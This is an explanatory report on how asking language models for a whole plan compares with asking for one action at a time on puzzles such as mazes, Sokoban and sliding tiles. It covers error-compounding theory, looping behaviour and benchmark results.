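# Single-step and multi-step prompting for planning with language models

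## The two ways of asking a model for a plan

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write plans, which are sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. A user or a test program can ask for a plan in two ways. In whole-plan prompting, the model writes the complete sequence in one response, and a game program or robot executes it without further input from the model. In stepwise prompting, the model writes one action, the program executes it, and the model then receives the new situation and a request for the next action. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of moves. The same model can do well on a puzzle when asked one way and badly when asked the other.

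### Planning problems

The simplest kind of planning problem is the classical one, which *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines as a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state fully describes the situation, for instance by listing the facts that hold in it. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the action is legal, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

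Let s₀ be the starting state and sₜ the state that results from taking action aₜ in state sₜ₋₁. A plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is valid if every aₜ is legal in sₜ₋₁ and the final state sₙ satisfies the goal. Some tests accept any valid plan, while others also compare its length with that of the shortest valid plan.

Classical problems are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result, and fully observable, meaning that the planner has access to the whole state. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two formats by what each action can depend on. In whole-plan prompting, which they call by the engineering term "open-loop", each action is chosen by π(aₜ | o₀), a function of the first observation alone. In stepwise prompting ("closed-loop"), it is chosen by π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the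 history of observations and actions so far.

In a deterministic, fully observable puzzle, the starting state and the rules determine every later state. A perfect reasoner would therefore do just as well writing the whole plan at once, so any performance gap between the formats must come from the model's imperfect reasoning or the test setup. But a web-browsing program with access to only part of a page gets facts from later observations that it could not have inferred from the first.

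### One maze, two prompts

Here is a maze of nine cells. S marks the player, X the destination, # a wall and a dot open floor.

```
S . #
# . .
X . #
```

A whole-plan prompt would contain the grid, the key to its symbols, the four legal moves (U, D, L and R for up, down, left and right) and a request such as "Write the complete list of moves that takes the player from S to X." A correct reply is "RDDL". The game program then makes the moves in the reply and checks whether the player has reached X.

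A stepwise prompt would contain the same grid, key and moves, but end with "Write the next move only." The program makes the move, redraws the grid and sends the prompt again, so the same solution takes four calls. In the table, slashes separate the rows of the grid.

| Call | Grid in the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `S.#` / `#..` / `X.#` | R |
| 2 | `.S#` / `#..` / `X.#` | D |
| 3 | `..#` / `#S.` / `X.#` | D |
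| 4 | `..#` / `#..` / `XS#` | L |

Suppose the model mistakenly moves right on the third move, into the dead end. If it wrote the whole plan at once, for example "RDRDL", the fourth move runs into a wall, the fifth takes the player back to the centre, and the plan ends there. In the stepwise format, the fourth prompt shows the player in the dead end, so the model can answer L, then D, then L, and arrive after six moves instead of four. A mistake that leaves the goal reachable is called a recoverable error. Working out where the player is after each move is called state tracking. The model has to do this itself to write "RDDL" in one go, whereas the program does it in the stepwise format.

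### Names for the formats

The literature has no settled names for the two ways of asking for a plan, and similar names have opposite meanings in different papers. *ING-VP* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six simple games, uses "one-step" for a complete plan in one response and "multi-step" for one action per call. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) uses "single-step" for one action per call and "multi-step planning" for several actions in one response, requested with the instruction "Plan exactly the next x actions." In this report, "single-step" means a whole plan in one response, and "multi-step" means one action per call. The names "whole-plan prompting" and "stepwise prompting" avoid the confusion.

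A turn is one call to the model together with its response. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of formats between the two by their control horizon, the number of actions the system executes before the next turn. A control horizon of 1 is stepwise prompting, and a control horizon as long as the plan is whole-plan prompting. With a horizon of 2, the model in the maze might write "RDDL", but the program would execute only "RD" and then request a new plan from the centre cell. Requesting a new plan from the current state is called re-planning. If the prompt also includes the old plan and its outcome, Wang and colleagues call this warm-starting.

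A few set-ups are harder to classify. The longest-horizon planner that Wang and colleagues tested still re-plans when an action fails, so it uses whole-plan prompting only until then. In one condition of *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the model writes a plan first, then acts one step at a time with the plan in its context. The model doesn't have to follow the plan, so this is stepwise prompting with extra text in the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried sending faulty plans back to the model with a list of the errors and asking for a complete new plan. This takes several turns, but the model doesn't act between them.

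### The puzzles

A grid maze is a larger version of the example above. Zhang and colleagues use grids of 11 by 11 cells with solutions of at most eight moves. Jiwatode and colleagues add locked doors and keys to some of their grids.

The 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 tray with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. The 15-puzzle is the same game on a 4-by-4 tray.

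In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one rod to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The classic version has three rods and takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Zhang and colleagues use an easier variant with four rods.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) counts a push as a deadlock if it makes a solvable room unsolvable. In a plain maze, a sliding-tile puzzle or the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the player can undo any legal move by reversing it, so an error only wastes time.

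Older tests often use Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges blocks on a table into a required set of stacks. The planner can move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it.

### Chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought is separate from both formats, although it is also often described as "step by step". In chain-of-thought, a model writes intermediate reasoning before its final answer, within a single response. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) produced this behaviour by including worked reasoning in the prompt's examples. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16% to 47%, and it has since become standard, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, do this without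 examples. Whole-plan prompting can include reasoning of any length. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), for example, Gemini 3 Pro used a variable budget of reasoning text on each Blocksworld problem and then wrote out the entire plan.

A chain of thought can look like a stepwise run. Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write down the state before and after each action of its Blocksworld plans. The layout resembles the maze table above, but the model computes every state itself, and if one is wrong, the rest of the plan builds on it. In a stepwise run, the states come from the game and are correct. Writing out the states helped GPT-4 very little. It solved 214 of 600 problems, compared with 206 with an ordinary prompt. A model can also combine the two methods by reasoning at length before each action of a stepwise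 run.

### Two lines of research

Nguyen and Shareghi (2024), in *One STEP at a time*, call the two schools of thought "plan-from-the-start" and "plan-on-the-go". The two schools developed around different problems.

Whole-plan tests come from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. Its researchers write problems in a formal notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and compare planners, programs that search for valid plans, at an International Planning Competition. Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models in a similar way. They gave GPT-4 and earlier OpenAI models the rules, starting state and goal of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and used the program VAL to check whether one plan per problem was valid. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 problems, or 34%. When the researchers replaced the names of actions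 and objects with misleading ones, which makes no difference to a conventional planner, GPT-4 solved 26.

Those figures no longer describe the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 much harder problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, added to the comparison in 2026, solved 245 with whole plans, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. A comparison of the two formats on a model from 2023 or 2024 therefore tests a model that is much worse at producing whole plans than the strongest models are now.

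Interactive prompting began in robotics and in tasks that require looking up information. A robot's plan can fail even when it is correct, because a gripper slips or somebody moves a cup, and Wang and colleagues give this as a reason that fixed plans are difficult to execute in the real world. In SayCan, a 2022 Google system, a language model rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step, and the system multiplied that rating by an estimate of how likely the skill was to work in the current situation. Inner Monologue, from the same year, added reports of success and failure to the prompt.

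The best-known method of this kind is ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In an ordinary stepwise run, the context before action t is the sequence of observations and actions so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). ReAct adds another kind of action, the "thought", which is free text that stays in the context for later steps but does not change the environment. A thought might break the task into parts or record that a search found nothing useful. The model then works in a loop of thought, action and observation. With one or two examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM-540B used this loop to beat systems trained specifically for the tasks, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household chores, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

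Researchers disagree about where ReAct's gain comes from. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced it to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test problems, and found that interleaving thoughts with actions was not the cause. Yao and colleagues' original ReAct experiments do not settle which format is better for planning, because their action-only baseline also took one action at a time and their chain-of-thought baseline lacked the Wikipedia search available to ReAct.

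### What else changes with the format

A study that switches from one format to the other usually changes several things besides the number of actions in each response.

| Factor | Whole-plan prompting | Stepwise prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the true state | Starting state only | Current state before every action |
| Reasoning per action | One response's reasoning serves all actions | Up to one response's reasoning for each action |
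| History in context | None | None, some or all of the earlier steps |
| Illegal moves | Invalidate the plan, or have no effect | No effect, an error message, a fresh retry or a ban |
| Number of attempts | One plan | Further moves up to a limit |
| Total compute | One call | One call per action |

Most studies focus on the state, but the differences in the other rows can hide or imitate its effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the stepwise prompts told the model to output one move and nothing else. The whole-plan prompts specified an answer format but didn't forbid other text, so the model could reason in writing first. An advantage for whole plans in that test could therefore be due to the reasoning. Other slips favour the stepwise prompts. The text-only whole-plan prompt for mazes, as printed in the paper's appendix, introduces the maze as a Tower of Hanoi and explains colours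 that a text grid does not have, while the stepwise prompt has the right key.

Studies also differ in what history they include in the prompt. Keeping past states, actions and reasoning makes the prompt grow with every step, which is called context accumulation. Zhang and colleagues ran their stepwise tests with and without a history, but in three of the six games the version with a history also let the model return to an earlier state, so the two versions differed in two ways. Nguyen and Shareghi keep past actions and observations in the prompt of the component that chooses actions, but not the reasoning behind those actions.

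How illegal moves are handled can determine whether a plan counts as a success. In the small maze, the plan "RRDDL" contains one illegal move, the second R, which runs into a wall. If the game ignores blocked moves, the player still reaches X, but a validator such as VAL rejects the plan. In a stepwise run, the program needs a way to handle an illegal move before it continues. Gumaan compares several options: recording the failed move and an error message in the prompt, asking again as though nothing had happened, describing the failure without repeating the move, or blocking the move from the model's output. The choice can affect a large share of a run. Gumaan cites a test on Chinese chess in which rejected moves made up a third of all calls in the failed trials of one protocol.

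A stepwise planner can also wander, turn back and try another route, which in effect gives it extra attempts. Wang and colleagues limit these by capping the number of model calls. If a task needs at least k actions, a planner that re-plans may call the model 2k / h times, where h is its control horizon. For a task of eight actions, that allows eight calls at a horizon of 2 or two calls at a horizon of 8, with at most 16 actions either way. Their planner that never re-plans still gets only one call, so the cap makes the comparison between horizons fairer than the comparison with a single whole plan.

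Compute is the factor that grows fastest. Suppose the rules and the current state take P tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and each past step adds c tokens to the prompt. Over n steps, a model prompted once per step has to read nP + c·n(n − 1)/2 tokens. With P = 500, c = 100 and n = 50, the total is 147,500 tokens, against 500 for a single whole-plan prompt. These totals exclude the reasoning that the model writes. Whole-plan prompting can be at a disadvantage there, because all the reasoning has to fit within the limit for one response, while a stepwise run gets a new allowance with every call. On some of the problems set by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro used all 65,536 of its reasoning tokens.

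## What theory predicts about errors, feedback and loops

### When feedback adds nothing

Control theory is the study of how to steer systems such as robots and chemical plants. Whole-plan prompting corresponds to open-loop control in this field, and stepwise prompting to closed-loop control. Engineers compared the two kinds of control long before language models existed. The lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* include the rule "In deterministic problems open loop is as good as closed loop."

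To prove this, let f(s, a) be the state that results from action a in state s, and let π be a closed-loop policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. From the starting state s₀, a planner can calculate a₁ = π(s₀), then s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), then a₂ = π(s₁), and so on, without executing anything. This list of actions leads through the same states as the policy would.

When outcomes depend on chance, choosing each step after seeing the last result can work better than following a fixed plan. An example from MIT OpenCourseWare is a two-game chess match in which a player can play boldly, and win or lose, or timidly, and draw or lose. Suppose bold play wins 45% of the time, timid play draws 90% of the time, and a tied match goes to one more game, which the player must play boldly. The best plan fixed in advance wins the match 42.5% of the time. A player who starts boldly and then plays timidly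 only when ahead wins 53.7% of the time.

A maze has no chance events of this kind, but a language model's own mistakes have a similar effect. After planning ten moves without feedback, a model may have the player's position wrong. A new picture of the grid corrects that error, but it doesn't correct a bad move chosen when the position was right.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. The probability that it gets L steps right in a row is p^L. If H is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen success rate s, then p^H = s, and taking logarithms gives

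H = ln(s) / ln(p).

This is Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which calls H the horizon length. For a success rate of 50%, H is 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete. To have a 50% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi, a model needs a per-step accuracy of about 0.906 with three disks (7 moves) and about 0.9993 with ten (1,023 moves).

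The formula assumes that p stays constant throughout the task, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single error makes the whole run fail. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration. Their experiments contradict the first assumption, since models that answered without reasoning became less accurate once their context contained earlier errors.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a more general version, in which the chance of surviving N steps is the product of (1 − λₜ) over all N steps. Here λₜ is the chance of failing at step t after surviving until then, and it can change during the run. They cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding program that used GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They point out that such figures don't prove that the first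 failure caused the later ones, because difficult tasks produce more of both.

On some tasks, accuracy falls with length in a different pattern. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts for eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, and found that a formula of the form p^L fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in how the model weighs earlier text add up, and produce a wrong answer only when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks before it drops. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy at length L is 1 − exp(−1/(rL²)), where r is a noise rate. If r is set to give 54% at 20 steps, the formula gives 96% at 10 steps and 18% at 40. The compounding formula with p = 0.97 also gives 54% at 20 steps, but 74% at 10 and 30% at 40. Raju and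 Netrapalli's formula fits most of their data well, but fails completely on one task. Where it holds, testing a model on short puzzles will overstate its ability to make long plans.

The evidence from longer, more varied tasks is mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, whereas the compounding formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for the long ones. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the gap to the tendency of an agent, a model that acts over many turns, to persist in an error once it has made one. But the average across all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% that the formula predicts from the short-task average. Persistent errors also don't explain a shortage of error-free runs, because the same number of errors concentrated in fewer runs leaves more runs with none. The long tasks may have contained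 harder steps.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that reliability often falls more slowly than p^L because most errors occur at a few key points in a text. In a maze, these points would be the junctions. If a model has 90% accuracy at each of four junctions and 99.9% on each of 16 corridor moves, its plan succeeds 65% of the time, and doubling the number of corridor moves lowers this only to 64%. They based their argument on other researchers' findings about ordinary text and did not fit it to data, so it is still a hypothesis when applied to plans.

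### The quadratic bound in imitation learning

A second well-known result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the learner's total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

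*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a quadratic bound on the learner's expected loss. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner fails at every step from then on, it loses T − t + 1 steps, including step t. The expected loss over all t is therefore at most T²ε. With ε = 0.03, the learner loses about 5 steps on average in a task of 20, and about 17 in a task of 40. The same paper proves that no learning method can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions.

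The compounding formula gives the chance of a perfect run, while the bound limits the average loss from errors. The bound also applies to a learner that sees the true state before every action. Even with this feedback, a mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed when the learner's extra cost grows only in proportion to the task length, T. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the learner's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, but otherwise u can be as large as T, which makes the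 growth quadratic again. Their training method, DAgger, lowers the error rate off the expert's path by collecting the expert's answers for states the learner has reached.

These bounds apply only by analogy, because language models don't learn mazes by copying a single expert. They still suggest that feedback is less useful to a model that has reached an unfamiliar position.

### Why stepwise prompting also compounds errors

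If every error is fatal, a stepwise run of L actions succeeds only when all L are correct. Its success rate is therefore also p^L, where p is now the accuracy of one action chosen when the model sees the true state. On a 20-step task, a whole plan with a per-step accuracy of 0.97 succeeds 54% of the time, while a stepwise run with a per-step accuracy of 0.93 succeeds 23% of the time. Under these conditions, stepwise prompting has a higher success rate only if seeing the state raises per-step accuracy.

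Prompting for one step at a time should often work better than prompting for a whole plan, because it removes one source of error. Suppose that at each step of a whole plan, the model updates the state correctly with probability v and then chooses a correct action with probability c. Each step then succeeds with probability p = vc. With v = 0.95 and c = 0.98, a 20-step plan succeeds 24% of the time. In the stepwise format, the game supplies the state, so v is 1 and the success rate rises to 67%.

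But c can fall when the format changes. A stepwise prompt may forbid reasoning, or its history may grow so long that the model overlooks something. Without a history, the model also chooses its route again on every call, so at a fork with two equally good routes, it may take one step along the first and then turn back towards the second. Taking a vote among several answers at each step can raise c, but it requires more calls.

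In robotics, feedback can make performance worse. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms to imitate an unlimited supply of computer-generated demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 actions and executed them all before observing the state again did far better.

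One possible reason is that a policy that chooses more often has more chances to make a random error. This can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that chose each action separately, using a state up to nine steps old, also performed well. Another possible reason is that the demonstrator was following a plan that the current state did not reveal. When Park and Levine made the demonstrator make a new random plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but did not disappear.

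Theory also gives a reason to use longer sequences. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that executing several actions without feedback prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away on their own. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this stability assumption by adding a small error to a robot's action and tracking how the error grew. The error did not consistently shrink, whether the robot continued its old sequence or re-planned, and re-planning rarely turned a growing error into a shrinking one. Puzzles are not stable in this sense either, because a player who is one cell out of place will usually stay out of place for the rest of a fixed plan.

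### What changes when errors are recoverable

The case for stepwise prompting is much stronger when the model can undo its mistakes. In a grid maze, every legal move changes the player's shortest distance to the destination by one. Suppose each move brings the player closer with probability q > 1/2 and otherwise takes it farther away, independently of earlier moves. The distance then follows a random walk that drifts towards zero.

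Let E(d) be the expected number of moves from distance d. One move takes the player to d − 1 or d + 1, so

E(d) = 1 + q·E(d − 1) + (1 − q)·E(d + 1), with E(0) = 0.

Meyer (2012), in *gamblers time to win*, uses the same kind of recurrence for the number of bets a gambler makes. Here, for q above 0.5, each move shortens the distance by 2q − 1 on average, so the expected number of moves from a distance of d is E(d) = d / (2q − 1), or L / (2q − 1) from a distance of L.

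The table applies this to a maze whose shortest solution is 20 moves. The second column shows the chance of making 20 correct moves in a row, which the model would need to do if any error meant failure. The last column assumes a limit of 40 moves, twice the minimum.

| Chance that a move is right | Success if any error is fatal | Expected moves if errors are recoverable | Success within 40 moves if errors are recoverable |
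|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 54% | 21 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 25 | 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 40 | 60% |
| 0.55 | Under 0.01% | 200 | 1% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the score of any real model. At q = 0.5 the expected number of moves is infinite, and below 0.5 the planner may never arrive. With q = 0.45, the chance of covering a distance of 20 is about 2%. Above 0.5, small differences in accuracy can greatly change the number of moves needed. To cover the same distance, a planner that is right 75% of the time needs 40 moves on average, and one that is right 55% of the time needs 200.

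Whole-plan prompting gains little when errors are reversible, because even one such error usually ruins the rest of a fixed plan. A reasoning model can correct errors in its draft before it gives the final plan, but it has to detect them without feedback from the game.

Many tasks, including Sokoban, fall between the two extremes. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe such cases with a three-state model, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. In their example, at each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, and about 60% survive if contaminated runs recover with probability 0.25 at each step.

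*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates a model of this type from the logs of real agents and calculates the chance that a run succeeds within a given number of steps. The calculation is valid only if the next step depends only on the current state, which is doubtful for a language model whose prompt includes its history.

Feedback also helps only if a model notices it. Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs none of the models acted on it. Correct information in the context therefore doesn't guarantee a correction, but the study can't show how often such systems recover because it included only failed runs.

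### Why a planner can get stuck in a loop

The random walk assumes that the model answers afresh each time, so a player who returns to a cell has another chance to get it right. A planner that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will repeat its mistake whenever it gets that prompt again.

Suppose a policy π depends only on the current state and always picks the same action there, and the puzzle is deterministic. If the player visits a state twice before reaching the goal, so that sᵢ = sⱼ with i < j, then the policy picks the same action both times. The next states are therefore equal as well:

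sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) = f(sⱼ, π(sⱼ)) = sⱼ₊₁.

The same argument applies to every later state, so the player repeats the states from sᵢ to sⱼ₋₁ forever. None of them is the goal, because the run would have ended there, and the player never finishes. In a puzzle with N states, such a player therefore either reaches the goal within N − 1 moves or never does.

The small maze in the previous section shows the problem. After the moves R and D, the player stands in the centre cell and the model mistakenly answers R, which leads into the dead end. From there it correctly answers L, and the player is back in the centre. If the prompt contains only the current grid, the fifth prompt is identical to the third. A model that answers R again will move the player back and forth between the two cells until it runs out of moves. An illegal move can cause an even shorter loop. If the game ignores the move and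 the prompt doesn't mention it, the next prompt is identical.

A planner with fixed answers, which always makes the same move from the same cell, can lose the whole advantage of recoverable errors. In a maze with only one route between any two cells, a player can undo a wrong turn only by coming back through the cell where it happened, and this planner will then make the same wrong turn again. To finish, it needs a correct answer for every cell on the route. If each answer has an independent chance q of being correct, it finishes with probability q^L, the same as if every error were fatal. With q = 0.9 and L = 20, this is 12%. A planner with the same accuracy that answers afresh on each visit finishes in 25 moves on average. In a maze with several routes, a planner with fixed answers can sometimes make a wrong turn and still arrive another way.

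Randomness breaks the loop because the model may choose a different move on a later visit. Language models normally choose each word fragment at random according to its estimated probability, and the temperature setting controls how much they favour the most likely one. If the correct move has probability q at each visit, the model chooses wrongly k times in a row with probability (1 − q)^k. Randomness helps much more when the model is unsure than when it is confidently wrong. A model that chooses the same wrong move 99% of the time needs 100 visits on average to choose a different one.

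If the prompt includes a memory of earlier moves, the fifth prompt in the maze differs from the third, so even a model with no randomness can change its answer. The model can also use this memory to search systematically. A player who records which exits it has tried, and backs out of a passage only after trying all of them, will reach the destination of any finite maze that has a route to it, walking each corridor at most twice. However, a language model won't necessarily use its history this way, and a record of past errors may make new ones more likely.

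### Predictions that experiments can test

In a deterministic, fully visible puzzle, the gap between the formats should shrink as a model gets close to producing perfect whole plans. It should reappear on longer puzzles, where small error rates matter again. Researchers can measure the sources of error separately. Asking for the state after a list of moves tests state tracking, and asking for the next move from a correct state tests how well the model chooses actions. Models that track states badly but choose actions well should gain the most from stepwise prompting.

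When errors are fatal, the ratio of the two success rates should grow with task length. Per-step accuracies of 0.97 and 0.93 give a ratio of 2.3 at 20 steps and 5.4 at 40.

Stepwise prompting should help more in mazes and sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can reverse every move, than in Sokoban. A higher move limit should raise scores in the reversible puzzles but can't help in Sokoban after a deadlock.

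Theory predicts that whole plans and stepwise runs will fail in different ways. Whole plans should fail because they contain illegal moves or end in the wrong place. Stepwise runs with no history and little randomness should often fail by repeating the same states until they reach the limit, and adding history or randomness should make this less common.

The best control horizon, the number of actions the model executes between turns, should depend on the main source of error. If errors come mainly from state tracking, success should fall as the horizon grows. If they come mainly from the model repeatedly switching between routes, a horizon of several actions should work better than one.

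## Head-to-head tests on mazes, Sokoban and sliding tiles

Zhang and colleagues published ING-VP, an early direct comparison of the two formats, in October 2024. They tested 15 language models on 300 levels from six games, asking them to solve each level both by giving a whole plan and by giving one move at a time. The mazes, Sokoban rooms and 15-puzzles can be solved in at most eight moves, and the Tower of Hanoi takes at least eight. The other two games are Sudoku, with only ten of the 81 cells blank, and eight queens, in which the player adds seven queens to a chessboard that already holds one so that no two attack each other. Thirteen models received every level both as a picture and as text, and the other two received only text.

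On text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, solved 24 levels (8.0%) with whole plans and 7 (2.3%) stepwise. GPT-4o solved 13 with whole plans and 10 stepwise. From these two models' results, Zhang and colleagues concluded that dividing a task into steps doesn't help and can even do harm.

### Which format won depended on the model

Other models' results don't fit that conclusion. The table shows success rates for four of them. The stepwise prompts included no history.

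| Model and input | All games, whole plan | All games, stepwise | Mazes, whole plan | Mazes, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 8.0% | 2.3% | 28% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, images | 7.0% | 0.3% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, text | 4.3% | 3.3% | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, images | 0.3% | 3.3% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 2.3% | 5.7% | 10% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, images | 2.7% | 1.0% | 10% | 4% |
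| GPT-4o mini, text | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini, images | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 4% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did more than twice as well with stepwise prompting as with whole plans on text, but worse on images. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues also write that stepwise prompting improved accuracy for most models, which their results don't support either. Across 28 combinations of model and input type, whole plans did better in 16 and stepwise prompting without a history in 12, and many of the differences are one or two levels out of 300. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have identical success rates in every game and format, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

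Nearly all the stepwise successes came from mazes. On text mazes, five of the seven commercial models did better stepwise, including GPT-4o, which solved 10 of the 50 stepwise and 6 with whole plans. GPT-4o did better overall with whole plans because of eight queens, the 15-puzzle and Sudoku, where it solved seven levels with whole plans and none stepwise. The faulty key in the whole-plan prompt for text mazes may have given stepwise prompting an advantage. That error can't explain GPT-4o's result on image mazes, where the whole-plan prompt had the right key but the model solved 1 maze with whole plans and 10 stepwise.

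### Why stepwise runs got stuck

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers varied less than GPT-4o's, even with the same setup. When Claude chose an illegal move, it tended to repeat it until it ran out of attempts. Theory predicts this loop for a planner whose answers don't vary.

The paper's measure of "action efficiency", the share of moves that change the game state, supports this explanation on text. In mazes, only 4.4% of Claude's stepwise moves had any effect, compared with 37.5% of the moves in its whole plans. In the 15-puzzle, 92.4% of its stepwise moves had an effect, but it solved no puzzles and made almost no progress, as would happen if it slid the same tiles back and forth.

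Repeated illegal moves can't be the main reason for the gap between the two models on images. Claude solved no mazes and GPT-4o solved ten, even though 25% of Claude's stepwise maze moves had an effect, compared with 6% of GPT-4o's.

The way the game handles illegal moves also helps to explain the results on eight queens. In ING-VP, placing a queen on an attacked square has no effect. When a model submits a whole plan, the game goes on to the next square in the list, so a long list can include several wrong guesses and still fill the board. When a model answers one step at a time without a history, an illegal placement can start a loop. With text input, Claude solved 9 of the 50 boards in one response, even though about a quarter of the squares it listed had no effect. When it answered one step at a time, it solved none, and more than 98% of its answers had no effect.

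Sudoku shows a similar contrast. Given puzzles as images, Claude had an average completion score of 47% when it gave the whole solution in one response and zero when it answered one step at a time. The score measures how close the final grid is to the solution. Filling ten blanks takes little planning, so the gap probably reflects repeated answers more than poor planning.

In ING-VP, adding a model's earlier outputs to the text prompts did not improve scores, though such a history could help break these loops. Claude stayed at 2.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 5.7% to 4.3%. In Sokoban, Sudoku and eight queens, the version with history also let models return to an earlier state. They often reached positions they could escape only by going back, but they almost never did so. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't recognise when their position was hopeless.

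Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the stepwise runs. In one, the model gave ten answers at each step and the program used the most common one. In the other, called forced planning, the model had to write a complete plan before giving its next move. They report that neither method made stepwise prompting perform as well as whole plans, but they support this with an example from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with success rates.

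Voting is a poor remedy for repetition because it removes much of the randomness in the model's answers. If the most common answer is an illegal move, the model will repeat it even more reliably. Forced planning is a more useful check because it lets the model write out the reasoning that the normal stepwise prompt forbids. If forced planning failed on many levels, the ban on reasoning would be an unlikely cause of the gap, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

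In mazes and Sokoban, Claude also tended to start with up or down when it wrote a whole plan, but with left or right when it worked step by step. Before the first move, both prompts show the same grid and the model has no earlier moves to keep track of, so this difference must come from the instructions rather than from any effect of seeing later states.

### Luck and low scores

Some successes may be due to luck. Zhang and colleagues found that models wrote plans much longer than the levels required, which they note can raise scores on simple levels. In a maze where blocked moves have no effect, a long, aimless plan will sometimes reach the exit.

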